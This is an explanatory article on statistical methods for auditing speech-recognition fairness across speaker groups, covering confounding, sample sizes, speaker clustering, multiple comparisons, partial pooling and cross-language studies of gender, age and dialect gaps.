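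Since each command either succeeds or fails, they used logistic regression, which predicts odds. The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 89% means odds of 0.89 / 0.11, or about 8.1. For gender alone, the model is:

ln(odds of success) = a + b × (1 for a man, 0 for a woman)

The researchers fit a and b to the data. The odds ratio, e^b, is men's odds divided by women's, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. To adjust for region, they add a term for each region, so that b compares women and men from the same region. They then check whether the conclusion about gender changes.

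| Comparison | Odds ratio, one attribute | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 1.05 (p = 0.017) | No longer significant with region added (p = 0.8) |
| Mid-Atlantic region against Asian group | 3.12 | 2.91 with age added |
| White against African American speakers | 1.59 | Still significant with age, gender or region added |

Odds ratios are easy to misread. The native regions had around three times the Asian group's odds of success, which Sekkat and colleagues describe as three times "more chance" of success. A success rate of 91% has three times the odds of a 77% rate but is only 1.2 times as high. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* found that the Asian and LatinX groups also had the highest error rates with newer models on the same dataset.

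The original gender gap was only about half a percentage point, since multiplying the odds of success by 1.05 raises a success rate of 89% to about 89.5%. The two poorly recognised groups supplied about 17% of the women's test recordings and 13% of the men's. If the success rate in those groups was about 13 points lower than elsewhere, this imbalance would be enough to produce the whole gap.

The gender gap may not have been real to begin with. The regression treats every recording as independent, which overstates the certainty of its results. Sekkat and colleagues also ran an analysis of variance, which found no significant gender difference even before adjustment. The difference between white and African American speakers is larger, but it comes from only 98 people, the only ones whose ethnicity the dataset records.

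Herron and colleagues say this regression takes intersections into account, but its equation only adds separate effects. It therefore assumes that the odds ratio between women and men is the same in every region, as is the effect of age. The success rates suggest that the effect of age varies, since older speakers were understood better than younger ones in the American regions but worse in the Asian and LatinX groups. This looks like an interaction that the model can't represent. The evidence is weak, though, because the recording counts imply that only about two Asian and six LatinX speakers in the test set were over 41.

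### When matching explains away a real harm

If men in the population speak a poorly recognised dialect more often than women, they get worse transcripts overall, even when matching speakers on dialect makes the gender gap disappear. An auditor who reports only the matched result leaves out this overall difference.

Discrimination law has dealt with the same problem. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule shut out most Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) cites the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who pointed out that comparing only applicants with the same schooling would have shrunk the racial gap. Controlling for diplomas would have hidden the effect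 of the rule being challenged. This mistake is called included-variable bias, and the opposite mistake, omitted-variable bias, is leaving out a factor that does matter.

Jung and colleagues analysed 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York and showed that the choice of controls can greatly affect the measured disparity. When they controlled only for the estimated risk that a person was carrying a weapon, police searched Black and Hispanic people more often than white people. The disparity was substantially smaller when the researchers controlled for every available variable.

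Speech audits have no obvious equivalent of that risk score. One candidate is how well human listeners understand a recording, since a recogniser can hardly be expected to transcribe words that nobody can make out. But listeners understand familiar accents more easily, so the choice of listeners would affect the result.

The freedom to choose controls can also be abused. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a survey, warns that conditional parity lets a decision-maker game the test, and recommends that experts in the field or in law choose the legitimate factors. A company could match on dialect, phone model and background noise until nearly every gap disappeared, without improving any transcripts.

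It makes sense to ask where an imbalance came from before adjusting for it. Black Americans are not mostly men, so the surplus of men among Fair-speech's Black speakers looks like an accident of recruitment, and removing its effect gives a better estimate of the gender gap outside the dataset. The native-speaker result is different because most Black Americans are native speakers of English, so their errors are part of how well a recogniser works for native speakers. Fair-speech does over-represent them, at up to 37% of its native speakers. If one native speaker in eight were Black, closer to the share in the US population, the Whisper figures above would give native speakers a WER of about 4.8%, still a percentage point higher than the non-native speakers' 3.8%. This estimate assumes that the dataset is otherwise representative.

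An audit therefore needs to state which question it is answering:

| Analysis | Question it answers | Result for gender in Fair-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages | Who had more errors in these recordings? | Men, at about twice women's rate |
| Averages weighted to reflect actual users | Who gets worse service in practice? | Unknown without data on the users |
| Matched comparison, averaged | Does gender make a consistent difference among otherwise similar speakers? | No significant difference |
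| Matched comparison, one combination at a time | For whom does gender make a difference? | Women do worse in some combinations, men in others |

### Noise, wording and unrecorded differences

Removing noisy recordings is also a form of matching. It makes sense if the noise is an accident of data collection, but Herron and colleagues note that some groups are more likely to have noisy recordings in real life, including people on low incomes in Fair-speech. Noise can also affect groups unequally. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, adding noise to another dataset, Common Voice, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's WER from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian accents but lowered it from 4.6% to 3.9% for Canadian accents. An audit that used only clean recordings would miss most of the gap between the two groups in noise.

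Herron and colleagues removed outliers because a few speakers had an average WER above 100%, which they took for individual anomalies. One such speaker can greatly raise the average of a small group. But the recogniser also fails these speakers completely, and if they are concentrated in one group, removing them hides part of that group's disadvantage.

Two studies suggest how much such problems can matter. Veliche and colleagues reported a WER of 4.5% for white speakers in Fair-speech with the small version of Whisper, while *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports 10.5% with the same model. For Black speakers, the figures are much closer, at 17.0% and 18.6%. Black speakers had 3.8 times the WER of white speakers in the first study and 1.8 times in the second. Differences in text normalisation or a few recordings on which Whisper produced runaway text might explain the discrepancy.

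Differences in wording can also create gaps. Participants in Fair-speech made up their own commands, but *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* mistakenly states that they all read the same sentences, and concludes that any gap must come from the sound or the model. Herron and colleagues checked the wording by counting words that were missing from an English dictionary. They found little variation between speakers, and the worst-served groups were not necessarily those with the most unusual vocabulary. This is reassuring, but the check can't detect differences in sentence length or in rare words that are in the dictionary.

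Scripts give researchers more control over the wording, but they don't remove the problem. In the Sonos test, the system correctly interpreted 99% of simple commands such as "play louder" but only 76% of requests to play particular music. If the share of music requests were ten percentage points higher in one group's scripts than in another's, that alone would produce a gap of 2.3 points, several times the gender gap. Sekkat and colleagues assumed that difficult scripts were evenly spread across groups. They also acknowledge that scripts erase differences in vocabulary and grammar between groups, which could hide real disadvantages.

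Auditors can't match speakers on an attribute that a dataset doesn't record, but they can check for imbalances indirectly. Herron and colleagues suggest looking at middle-aged speakers, because a large gap between people in their thirties and people in their fifties probably means that the groups differ in something besides age. Fair-speech failed this check before matching and passed it afterwards, which is encouraging, but the check only catches imbalances that vary with age.

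Jung and colleagues recommend calculating how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn a result. With Whisper large-v2, the gap between Black and white speakers is 5.6 points. By a rough calculation, a hidden factor that raised a person's WER by 20 points would have to be 28 percentage points more common among the Black speakers to explain the whole gap. African American English could well be that much more common among them. Fair-speech doesn't record dialect, and even if it did, an auditor who matched speakers on dialect would face the same objection as one who controlled for diplomas in *Griggs*.

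## How many speakers a crossed comparison needs

Each attribute an auditor adds to a comparison divides the same speakers into more groups. The Sonos dataset has 572 test speakers in 80 crossed groups (2 genders × 5 age bands × 8 regions or origins), or about seven per group. Some groups have far fewer. The Asian category, for example, has 32 speakers, an average of about three for each combination of age and gender.

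Sekkat and colleagues set a minimum number of speakers for each group, partly to give their tests enough statistical power, which is the chance that a test will detect a real gap of a given size. Whether seven speakers are enough depends mostly on how much people in the same group differ from one another.

### Speakers, not recordings

The Sonos test speakers made 94,504 recordings, about 165 each, so an average crossed group of about seven speakers has nearly 1,200 recordings. But recordings by the same person share a voice, an accent and usually a microphone. If the recogniser transcribes one of the seven speakers poorly, all 165 or so of her recordings raise the group's WER.

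The standard error of a group's WER is the typical distance between the measured figure and the true figure for everyone the group represents. For a per-speaker average:

standard error² = (between-speaker SD² + within-speaker SD² / recordings per speaker) / number of speakers

Suppose that speakers in a group differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each speaker's recordings vary with a standard deviation of 30 points. Seven speakers with ten recordings each give a standard error of 6.7 points. With 165 recordings each, the standard error falls to 5.7 points, and even a million recordings each would hardly lower it further. An auditor who treated all 165 recordings from each speaker as independent would calculate a standard error of about 1 point, which is nearly six times too small.

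Sekkat and colleagues left speaker identity out of their regression, arguing that modelling speakers would complicate the method "without bringing massive improvements". If the speakers in their test differ even roughly as much as those in this example, the improvement would be large.

In *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021) simulated two groups with the same true WER and 5,000 ten-word utterances each. A test at the 5% level should find a false gap between them in 5% of simulations. The usual method, which ignores who is speaking, found one in 8.0% of simulations when each group had 500 fairly similar speakers, and in 42.6% when each had 100 speakers who differed more.

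### The formula for two groups

Suppose an auditor compares two crossed groups with n speakers each, and speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of s points within each group. The gap between the groups' average WERs has a standard error of s × √(2/n). The gap is statistically significant if it is more than z_a standard errors from zero, where z_a is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

A true gap exactly at that threshold would reach significance only half the time, since the measured gap is as likely to fall below the true one as above it. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Calling that extra distance z_b and the true gap d gives d = (z_a + z_b) × s × √(2/n). Solving for n gives the formula in Herron and colleagues:

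n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²

They assume a gap of 10 points and a between-speaker standard deviation of 15 points, which they consider reasonable given their Fair-speech results. This gives 2 × 2.8² × 15² / 10², or about 35 speakers per group. The paper describes a one-sided test, which detects a gap in only one direction and has a z_a of 1.645, but that test would need only about 28 speakers per group. The published figure of 35 is right for a two-sided test, which suits most audits better because gaps such as the one between women and men have appeared in both directions.

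With the same standard deviation and 80% power, the formula gives the following numbers. The last column uses a version for interactions, derived below.

| Size of gap or interaction | Speakers per group, comparing two groups | Speakers per group, testing an interaction between four groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 141 | 283 |
| 10 points | 35 | 71 |
| 15 points | 16 | 31 |
| 20 points | 9 | 18 |

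Halving the gap an audit needs to detect quadruples the number of speakers it needs. By the same formula, an audit with ten speakers per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 19 points or more, and one with seven per group only gaps of about 22 or more. With seven per group, a true 10-point gap would reach significance about one time in four.

These figures depend most on the assumed standard deviation, because the required number of speakers grows with its square. If the standard deviation in a poorly served group is 30 points instead of 15, which is plausible when the recogniser fails some speakers completely, detecting a 10-point gap requires 141 speakers per group. For an accurate recogniser with a WER of 4%, the spread and the gaps of interest will be smaller. Detecting a 2-point gap with a standard deviation of 5 points requires 98 speakers per group.

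The formula also treats the standard deviation as known and the averages as normally distributed, so it slightly understates the smallest detectable gap for small groups. With ten speakers per group, a t-test, which estimates the spread from the data, can reliably detect gaps of about 20 points, not 19. The formula also assumes that both groups are the same size. If one group has seven speakers, adding more to the other soon stops helping, and even an unlimited number would not let the auditor reliably detect gaps smaller than about 16 points.

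Finally, the speakers have to be roughly a random sample of the people they represent. If all 35 come from one school or one recruitment agency, the formula can't be used to estimate how far their average is from the wider group's.

### Testing an interaction

An interaction is a difference between two gaps, so it combines the sampling error of four groups. With n speakers in each, its standard error is 2s/√n, which is √2 times that of a gap between two of the groups. The required number of speakers per group therefore doubles:

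n = 4 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²

Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 71 speakers in each of four groups, or 283 in all. Among Dutch children, the gender gap differed by 13.8 points between the south and the transitional region. If those children's scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, detecting that difference would take about 37 children per group, but the groups had between 9 and 15.

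Interactions are also often smaller than the average gap. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, works through a case in which a second attribute reduces an effect by 70%, and concludes that such a study needs four times as many subjects per group as a study of the original effect. In an audit, this could be a gender gap of 10 points in one dialect and 3 in another. Detecting that 7-point interaction in a single two-by-two table takes 144 speakers per group, 577 in total, which is slightly more than the whole Sonos test set.

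Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers a milder variation. Suppose the gender gap is 12.5 points in one dialect and 7.5 in another, so the average gap is 10 points and the interaction is 5. In a balanced sample, the interaction is half the size of the average gap and has twice the standard error, so the auditor needs 4² = 16 times as many speakers. About 71 speakers in total are enough for the average gap, but the interaction requires about 1,130.

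Gelman states that the factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the average gap. If the gap is 20 points in one dialect and zero in the other, the interaction is twice the average gap and needs no more speakers to detect. If the gap reverses completely between dialects, the interaction is even easier to detect relative to the average gap, which may be close to zero. A modest test set can therefore reveal large interactions but is close to useless for ordinary ones.

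A small study that finds a significant interaction will probably exaggerate it. Gelman calculates that a study with just enough speakers for 80% power to detect the average gap has only 10% power to detect an interaction half as large. The estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true size. In the dialect example, significant estimates of a true 5-point interaction would average about 17 points.

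Concluding that two gaps differ because only one is significant is a common bad inference, according to Data Colada. Auditors sometimes make it when they test each gap separately instead of testing the interaction. For the Dutch readers, this inference would suggest that gender matters for teenagers but not for older adults, whose gap was twice as large but not significant.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) tested whether race and gender interact in Koenecke and colleagues' interviews with Black and white speakers. Treating the 4,282 clips as independent, they found strong evidence of an interaction (p < 0.001). When they first averaged each of the 105 speakers' clips, they still found clear separate effects of race and gender but no longer found evidence of an interaction.

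Herlihy and colleagues say that an interaction may still exist, and their study was too small to settle the question. The gender gap was about 7 points larger among Black speakers than among white speakers. If speakers had a standard deviation of 15 points and the groups were equal in size, then by the formula a test with 105 people would have about a 22% chance of detecting an interaction of that size.

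### Many comparisons and the worst-looking group

Eighty groups form 3,160 pairs. If a recogniser were equally accurate for all 80, an auditor who tested every pair at the 5% level would still expect about 158 significant gaps.

Even an audit of single attributes can involve many tests. Veliche and colleagues made 32 pairwise comparisons in Fair-speech, including 21 between ethnic groups, and reported 95% confidence intervals without describing any correction for the number of tests. Sixteen of the 32 were significant, far more than the one or two expected by chance. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, 11 of the 16 would remain significant under the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. These 11 include all six gaps between Black speakers and other ethnic groups, which would pass easily, but not the gap between native and non-native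 speakers.

Ranking groups causes a similar problem even if the auditor runs no tests. Suppose all 80 groups have the same true WER and seven speakers each, and WER varies between speakers within a group with the usual standard deviation of 15 points. Each group's measured WER then has a standard error of 15/√7, or 5.7 points. The highest of 80 independent, normally distributed scores is on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the worst group will appear about 14 points worse than average, and the best about 14 points better. If the true WER is 20% in every group, an auditor would typically report a range from 6% to 34%.

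More speakers help, but slowly. With 35 per group, or 2,800 in total, the worst group would still appear about 6 points above average. Real WERs also tend to have a long upper tail because the recogniser fails almost completely on a few speakers. The worst group may therefore look worse than it would under the normal distribution.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in six measures of differences between groups, including the gap between the best and worst groups, the ratio between them and the variance across groups. Foulds and colleagues' measure of intersectional fairness, ε, is based on the ratio, so it will also tend to come out too high when groups are small. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups, the bias grew with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a system is more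 unfair by region than by gender simply because there are more regions.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues give a simple correction:

true variance between groups ≈ observed variance − average squared standard error

If the scores of the 80 groups have a standard deviation of 8 points, their observed variance is 64. Sampling error accounts for 225/7, or about 32, of that, which leaves a true variance of about 32, or a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. The auditor can estimate from this how much the groups really differ, but not which ones are badly served.

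When Herron and colleagues ranked crossed groups in Fair-speech, they decided which groups had enough speakers by putting the estimated gap into the sample-size formula, instead of a gap chosen in advance. This is circular, because a group whose gap is large by chance then seems to need very few speakers. With a standard deviation of 15 points, an apparent gap of 40 points would need only three. Their worst group for Whisper was a crossed group of Native Hawaiian speakers, although Native Hawaiian speakers as a whole did much better than Black speakers. Fair-speech has only 22 speakers in its Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander category, so any crossed group within it is tiny. Herron and colleagues warn that extreme groups carry a higher risk of wrong conclusions.

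### Resampling speakers

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty from the data without a formula for the standard error. Because recordings are clustered by speaker, the auditor draws speakers at random from each group, allowing repeats, and keeps all of each chosen speaker's recordings. The auditor then recalculates the gap, repeats this process thousands of times and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

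Resampling speakers works for any measure of error and is easy to explain, but it is unreliable for tiny groups. Suppose a recogniser almost completely fails one person in ten in some group. A sample of seven has a 48% chance of including nobody like that, and resampling those seven can't produce such a person. The resulting interval may then be narrow and much too low.

Herlihy and colleagues found the same weakness in hospital data when comparing a model's performance across 32 groups by race, age and gender. Intervals from bootstrapping each group separately missed the true value much too often. Intervals contained the true value about as often as stated when the researchers pooled the groups' estimates of spread, assuming the spread was the same in every group. This assumption could be a problem for an audit of speech recognition if results vary most within the worst-served groups.

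Bootstrapping does not remove the inflation of the worst group either. Resampling adds random variation to scores that already contain some. In simulations by Lum and colleagues where all groups performed equally, 95% intervals for the variance between groups never contained the true value of zero. Intervals computed after subtracting both sources of variation contained it in 93% to nearly 100% of simulations, depending on the scenario.

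### A model with an effect for each speaker

Liu and colleagues propose a mixed-effects Poisson regression, which models the number of errors in each utterance. "Mixed effects" means that the model estimates a fixed difference between groups and also allows speakers to vary at random within them. For utterance j by speaker i:

errors ~ Poisson(λ)

ln λ = ln(words in the reference) + group effect + speaker effect + effects of other variables

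Here λ is the expected number of errors. The speaker effects follow a normal distribution around zero, and the model estimates their spread from the data. Raising e to the power of the difference between two group effects gives the ratio of the two groups' WERs. The Poisson distribution has no upper limit, so the model can handle utterances with more errors than words.

In the simulations where ignoring speakers produced up to 42.6% false positives, this model's rate stayed at about 5%. That is a best case, because Liu and colleagues generated the data from the same kind of model they fitted. Their tests on real recordings are more persuasive. With the usual method, men had a significantly lower WER than women on the "clean" part of the LibriSpeech test data (40 speakers) and a significantly higher one on the harder part (33 speakers). Neither difference was significant when the model included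 speaker effects.

| Men's WER divided by women's | Ignoring speakers (95% interval) | With speaker effects (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, clean | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| LibriSpeech, harder | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |

A Poisson model can also adjust for confounders. In another simulation, a nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% was present in 90% of one group's utterances and 10% of the other's. The usual method reported a false gap 83% of the time, compared with 5% for a Poisson model that included the factor.

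A Poisson model adds complexity and assumptions. It assumes that the variance of the error count equals its mean, but a recogniser stuck in a loop can insert dozens of words into one utterance, which pushes the variance far above the mean. The model also compares error rates as ratios, so an interaction means that the ratio between women and men varies with another attribute, rather than the gap in percentage points. It tests only the terms that the auditor includes, so an intersectional audit needs a term for each crossed group or for the interactions between attributes.

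Including speaker effects can change the estimate as well as its uncertainty. Veliche and colleagues applied the model to a Meta recogniser whose pooled WER on Fair-speech was 4.9% for Black speakers and 4.0% for white speakers, a ratio of about 1.2. The model's estimate of the ratio was nearly 2. This may be because a few very poorly recognised white speakers raised the pooled figure but had less influence on the model, which works on a logarithmic scale and assumes the same spread of speakers in every group. An audit should report the plain averages too, so that readers can see such differences.

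### Borrowing information from other groups

Partial pooling estimates a small group's WER by combining its own score with information from all the groups. In the simplest version:

estimate = overall average + R × (group's score − overall average)

R = variance between groups / (variance between groups + s²/n)

R is the weight on the group's own data. It approaches 1 as the number of speakers n grows, and falls towards zero when the group is small or the groups differ little.

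In the earlier example, the true variance between groups was about 32 and s²/n for seven speakers was also about 32, so R is 0.5. Suppose the overall average is 20% and one group of seven, say older women from one region, has a measured WER of 44%. Partial pooling puts their WER at 32%. The same score would give a higher estimate if more speakers stood behind it:

| Speakers in the group | Measured WER | Weight on the group's own data | Estimated WER |
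|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 44% | 0.50 | 32% |
| 35 | 44% | 0.83 | 40% |
| 70 | 44% | 0.91 | 42% |

This reduces the average error across many groups. Extreme group scores are usually due partly to chance, and the method removes roughly that part. In the hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found that three methods of this kind were substantially more accurate than averaging each group separately, and that the improvement was largest in groups of 25 patients or fewer.

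But if the older women's true WER is 44%, the model's estimates over repeated audits with seven such speakers would average 32%, which is 12 points too low. Even when their measured WER is exactly 44%, the model's 95% interval runs from about 24% to 40% and excludes the true value. A larger group with the same true WER would appear much worse served. Since test sets often contain the fewest speakers from minorities, partial pooling can systematically understate the problems of the people an intersectional audit is meant to find.

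More refined versions pull each group's estimate towards what its attributes predict. Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression includes effects for single attributes and for each crossed group, with a penalty that shrinks effects the data do not clearly support. In the interviews by Koenecke and colleagues, the regression pulled the highest WERs (Black men) and the lowest (white women) towards the middle, more strongly when the analysis used speakers instead of clips.

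Health researchers do something similar with multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates it on simulated blood-sugar data for 33,000 people in 384 crossed groups. The groups' measured averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 units, and partial pooling narrowed the range to 34.2 to 48.1.

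MAIHDA uses two models. The first includes only an overall average and a random effect for each crossed group, and shows how much the groups differ in total. The second adds effects for single attributes, such as age and gender, so that the random effects capture only what the sum of those effects doesn't explain. The drop in between-group variance from the first model to the second measures how much of the inequality is additive.

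Suppose additive effects explain about 69% of the variance between groups in the speech example, leaving 10 of the original 32. If age, gender and region together predict a WER of 30% for the older women, their measured 44% includes an apparent interaction of 14 points. The weight on their own data is now 10 / (10 + 32), or 0.24, so the estimate is 33%, with an interaction of only 3 points. The prediction is a more sensible starting point than the overall average, but the method now gives even less weight to an exceptional group's own data.

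Evans and colleagues say that this shrinkage partly relieves the problem of multiple comparisons. Simulations have given good results with averages as low as about ten people per group, but researchers have not established how widely that holds. Evans and colleagues advise checking whether the smallest groups all belong to one minority, because the estimates for that whole minority will then be conservative. *Understanding unequal ageing* also notes a dispute about what MAIHDA results mean for intersectional disadvantage. The safest practice is to publish each group's raw score, number of speakers and pooled estimate side by side.

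### Fewer groups, stricter tests and new speakers

Merging groups is the simplest way to get more speakers into each group. Reducing the Sonos data to two age bands and three regions would give 12 crossed groups of about 48 speakers each, enough on average to detect a 10-point gap. Herron and colleagues recommend merging middle-aged groups and suggest that an "other" category may be justified for very rare groups.

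Merging groups can hide the differences that the audit was looking for. An "other" category doesn't describe any particular group, and even the existing groups may be too broad. Sekkat and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should probably have separated Indian English from the rest of their Asian category, which would have split 32 test speakers into two smaller groups. Auditors should decide on mergers before seeing the error rates. Otherwise, they can try different age bands until a gap appears or disappears.

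Correcting for multiple tests prevents most false alarms but requires many more speakers. With a Bonferroni correction for all 3,160 pairs of Sonos groups, detecting a 10-point gap would take about 120 speakers per group, or 9,600 in total. Less strict methods need fewer speakers and limit the expected share of false findings among the gaps an audit reports, which makes more sense for a first search. Choosing a few comparisons in advance reduces the number of speakers needed even further.

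An auditor can recruit far fewer speakers by using one set to find groups with suspected gaps and a separate confirmation set to test them. Splitting the Sonos speakers in half would leave fewer than four per group at each stage, so it would be better to recruit new people for the confirmation set. Testing one suspected 10-point gap takes 35 new speakers from the suspected group and 35 from a comparison group, compared with the 2,800 speakers needed to have 35 in each of the 80 groups. The speakers have to be new because more recordings from the original seven in a group would repeat whatever was unusual about those seven.

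Confirmation catches false alarms but can't recover a group that the first stage missed. If a group has seven speakers and a true WER 10 points above average, its measured WER has only about a one-in-four chance of reaching 14 points above average. Among 80 equally served groups, the highest measured WER typically reaches that level by chance.

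## Whether the patterns carry over to other languages and settings

The worst-served groups in the Dutch and American tests were often small, and many results came from the same few collections of recordings. The evidence of a real pattern is much stronger if a group fares badly again with new speakers, a different recogniser or another setting.

Word error rates (WERs) are not comparable between languages. Some languages put into one long word what English spreads over several, so a single mistake raises the WER more, and Japanese doesn't put spaces between words. Auditors can instead compare languages by the gap between groups within each one, or by which group has the highest error rate. Most of the recognisers below date from 2024 or earlier, so their error rates are out of date, but it is still unknown whether the patterns repeat.

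### Gender gaps in 19 languages

*Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* (Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues, 2024) compared how well Whisper large-v3 and Meta's SeamlessM4T recognize men's and women's speech across languages. Two of its three public collections, Common Voice and Fleurs, contain sentences read aloud in 19 languages, and the third, VoxPopuli, contains European Parliament speeches in 11 of those languages. The models recognized women's speech more accurately in some languages and men's in others, and the direction of the gap also depended on the collection.

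| Women's error rate minus men's, in points | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | +1.1 ± 5.3 | +1.1 ± 3.3 |
| Fleurs | −1.0 ± 1.9 | −0.8 ± 0.7 |
| VoxPopuli | −0.1 ± 2.2 | −0.3 ± 2.2 |

The first number is the average over languages, and the second appears to be the standard deviation between them. The average gender gaps are small, but for Whisper on Common Voice, the spread implies that gaps of five points in either direction are common. These mostly cancel out in the average, much as the gaps between Dutch girls and boys did across regions.

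The gaps for single languages are less certain than the published significance tests suggest. Attanasio and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of recordings per comparison and ran a t-test on the resulting averages. If the test counts each sample as a separate observation, as their description suggests, they could make almost any gap significant by drawing more samples. Some comparisons also include few speakers. The Yoruba part of Common Voice has 14 men and 20 women. Fleurs doesn't identify its speakers, so the researchers used software to group similar voices and found 13 men and 16 women in English.

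Attanasio and colleagues also compared men with Common Voice contributors who chose "other" as their gender, using between 8 and 86 recordings in each of five languages. The results ranged from a 53% higher error rate with SeamlessM4T in Catalan to a 2% lower one with Whisper in Spanish. They rightly call this comparison exploratory.

Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary didn't consistently predict which languages had a gap. But women tended to do better relative to men in languages where a simple classifier could more easily tell them apart using Whisper's internal representation of their speech (a correlation of −0.65 across 19 languages). The researchers checked this for only one model on one collection, and the correlation doesn't explain why Whisper separates the voices better in some languages.

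### Age, dialect and model size

*Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard, 2024) also examines age and dialect. The researchers tested eight models from the Whisper and MMS families on Common Voice and VoxPopuli. Across all languages and models, 29% of the comparisons between women and men showed a significant gap, with men served worse in 17% of comparisons and women in 11%. When the researchers grouped speakers by both gender and age, the models served young men especially poorly. In the Dutch recordings, however, men's disadvantage was largest among older adults.

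Even within one language, young men were not consistently the worst-served group. Van Zee and colleagues compared combinations of gender, age and dialect among 1,829 speakers of seven Spanish dialects. They found no gender gap overall, but there was one in every dialect except perhaps that of Spain. The groups that fared badly were Mexican women under 40, Andean men under 40, and women in their sixties from the River Plate region around Buenos Aires and Montevideo.

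The reliability of that list depends on how many people are in each group, which the paper doesn't report. Seven dialects, two genders and, say, six age bands would make 84 groups of about 22 people on average. By the earlier sample-size formula, that is too few to detect a 10-point gap reliably, and some groups, such as women in their sixties from one region, are probably smaller than average.

Van Zee and colleagues claim that larger, more accurate models are less fair. They measured the gap in relative terms, and a relative gap can grow while the gap in points shrinks, as when WERs fall from 44% to 10% for men and from 40% to 8% for women. Veliche and colleagues saw something similar in Fair-speech, where the larger of two Whisper models had lower WERs in all categories but a wider relative gap by linguistic background. Calling the larger models "less fair" is defensible, but no group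 in these examples would be better served by the smaller model.

Model size may also affect the gender gap. Swain, Van Zee and Søgaard, in *On Mitigating Performance Disparities in Multilingual Speech Recognition*, found that larger models did slightly better with female speakers across languages, regardless of the method used for further training. If men already have the higher WER more often than women, a small advantage for women would widen the typical gap.

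Some comparisons are between groups whose transcripts are both useless. One Whisper model in the paper's appendix has a WER of 207% for women and 130% for men in Hong Kong Chinese. Counting significant gaps gives this gap the same weight as one in a language the model can transcribe.

### The same recordings with different recognisers

In *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues argue that gaps between groups depend on the model, the data and the task together. Two audits can therefore reach different results because their recognisers, speakers or analyses differ. To tell which difference is responsible, researchers need comparisons that change only one of these at a time.

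*A Deep Dive into the Disparity of Word Error Rates* (Rai, Jaiswal and Mukherjee, 2023) compares YouTube's captions with transcripts from a small English-only Whisper model for the same 9,860 technical lectures, given in English at Indian universities by 332 lecturers. The two systems' word error rates had a correlation of 0.81 across lectures, so they largely made more errors on the same recordings. Both performed worst for men, lecturers from southern India and those who began teaching in 1980 or earlier.

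This agreement is weaker evidence about the speakers than it seems, because anything wrong with a recording or its reference transcript affects both recognisers. Rai and colleagues noticed that the most experienced lecturers used more filler words and often wrote on a blackboard, which adds noise. The gaps also varied more in size than in direction. Men's median WER was 0.9 points higher than women's with YouTube and 2.3 points higher with Whisper.

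The lecture study doesn't report results for combinations of attributes. It comes closest when it describes the five lectures with the highest WERs, all given by men. But men gave 94% of the lectures, so five lectures picked at random would all be by men about three times in four.

In *SD-QA*, Faisal, Keshava and colleagues (2021) compared combinations of speaker attributes. They had 255 people in 24 dialect groups across five languages read out questions as they would ask a friend or a voice assistant. Speakers of every English variety read the same questions, so wording can't explain the gaps in accuracy between varieties. The researchers ran the English recordings through two Google recognisers, one for American English and one for the speaker's own variety.

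| WER | American recogniser: women | American recogniser: men | Local recogniser: women | Local recogniser: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern India | 14.4% | 12.9% | 17.0% | 18.6% |
| Northern India | 8.6% | 15.8% | 11.7% | 19.2% |
| Australia | 10.9% | 11.0% | 9.7% | 11.1% |
| Ireland | 9.1% | 10.3% | 8.9% | 10.7% |
| New Zealand | 10.3% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| Nigeria | 15.2% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 10.7% |

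Changing the recogniser reversed the gender gap in southern India, from 1.4 points against women to 1.6 points against men. Elsewhere it moved the gap by less than 1.5 points. The gap differs more between varieties. With the American recogniser, it is 7 points against men in northern India and zero in Australia. In these results, the choice of speakers seems to matter more than the choice of recogniser, though both recognisers are Google systems and may well have much in common.

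Unrelated recognisers can differ more. *The Balancing Act* (Kulkarni, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) compared three Whisper models with MMS on 740 Portuguese recordings from Brazil. Every speaker read the same passage from Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, although the abstract describes the material as casual conversation. All three Whisper models had a significantly higher WER for women, while MMS had no significant gap. MMS was also more accurate overall, but in Spanish, van Zee and colleagues found the best MMS model no better than the smallest Whisper. One possible reason for MMS's better accuracy in Portuguese is that the recordings last about two minutes, which may cause errors in Whisper because it works in 30-second pieces. Another is that MMS was trained largely on people reading religious texts aloud, which is closer to reading a novel than to most other speech.

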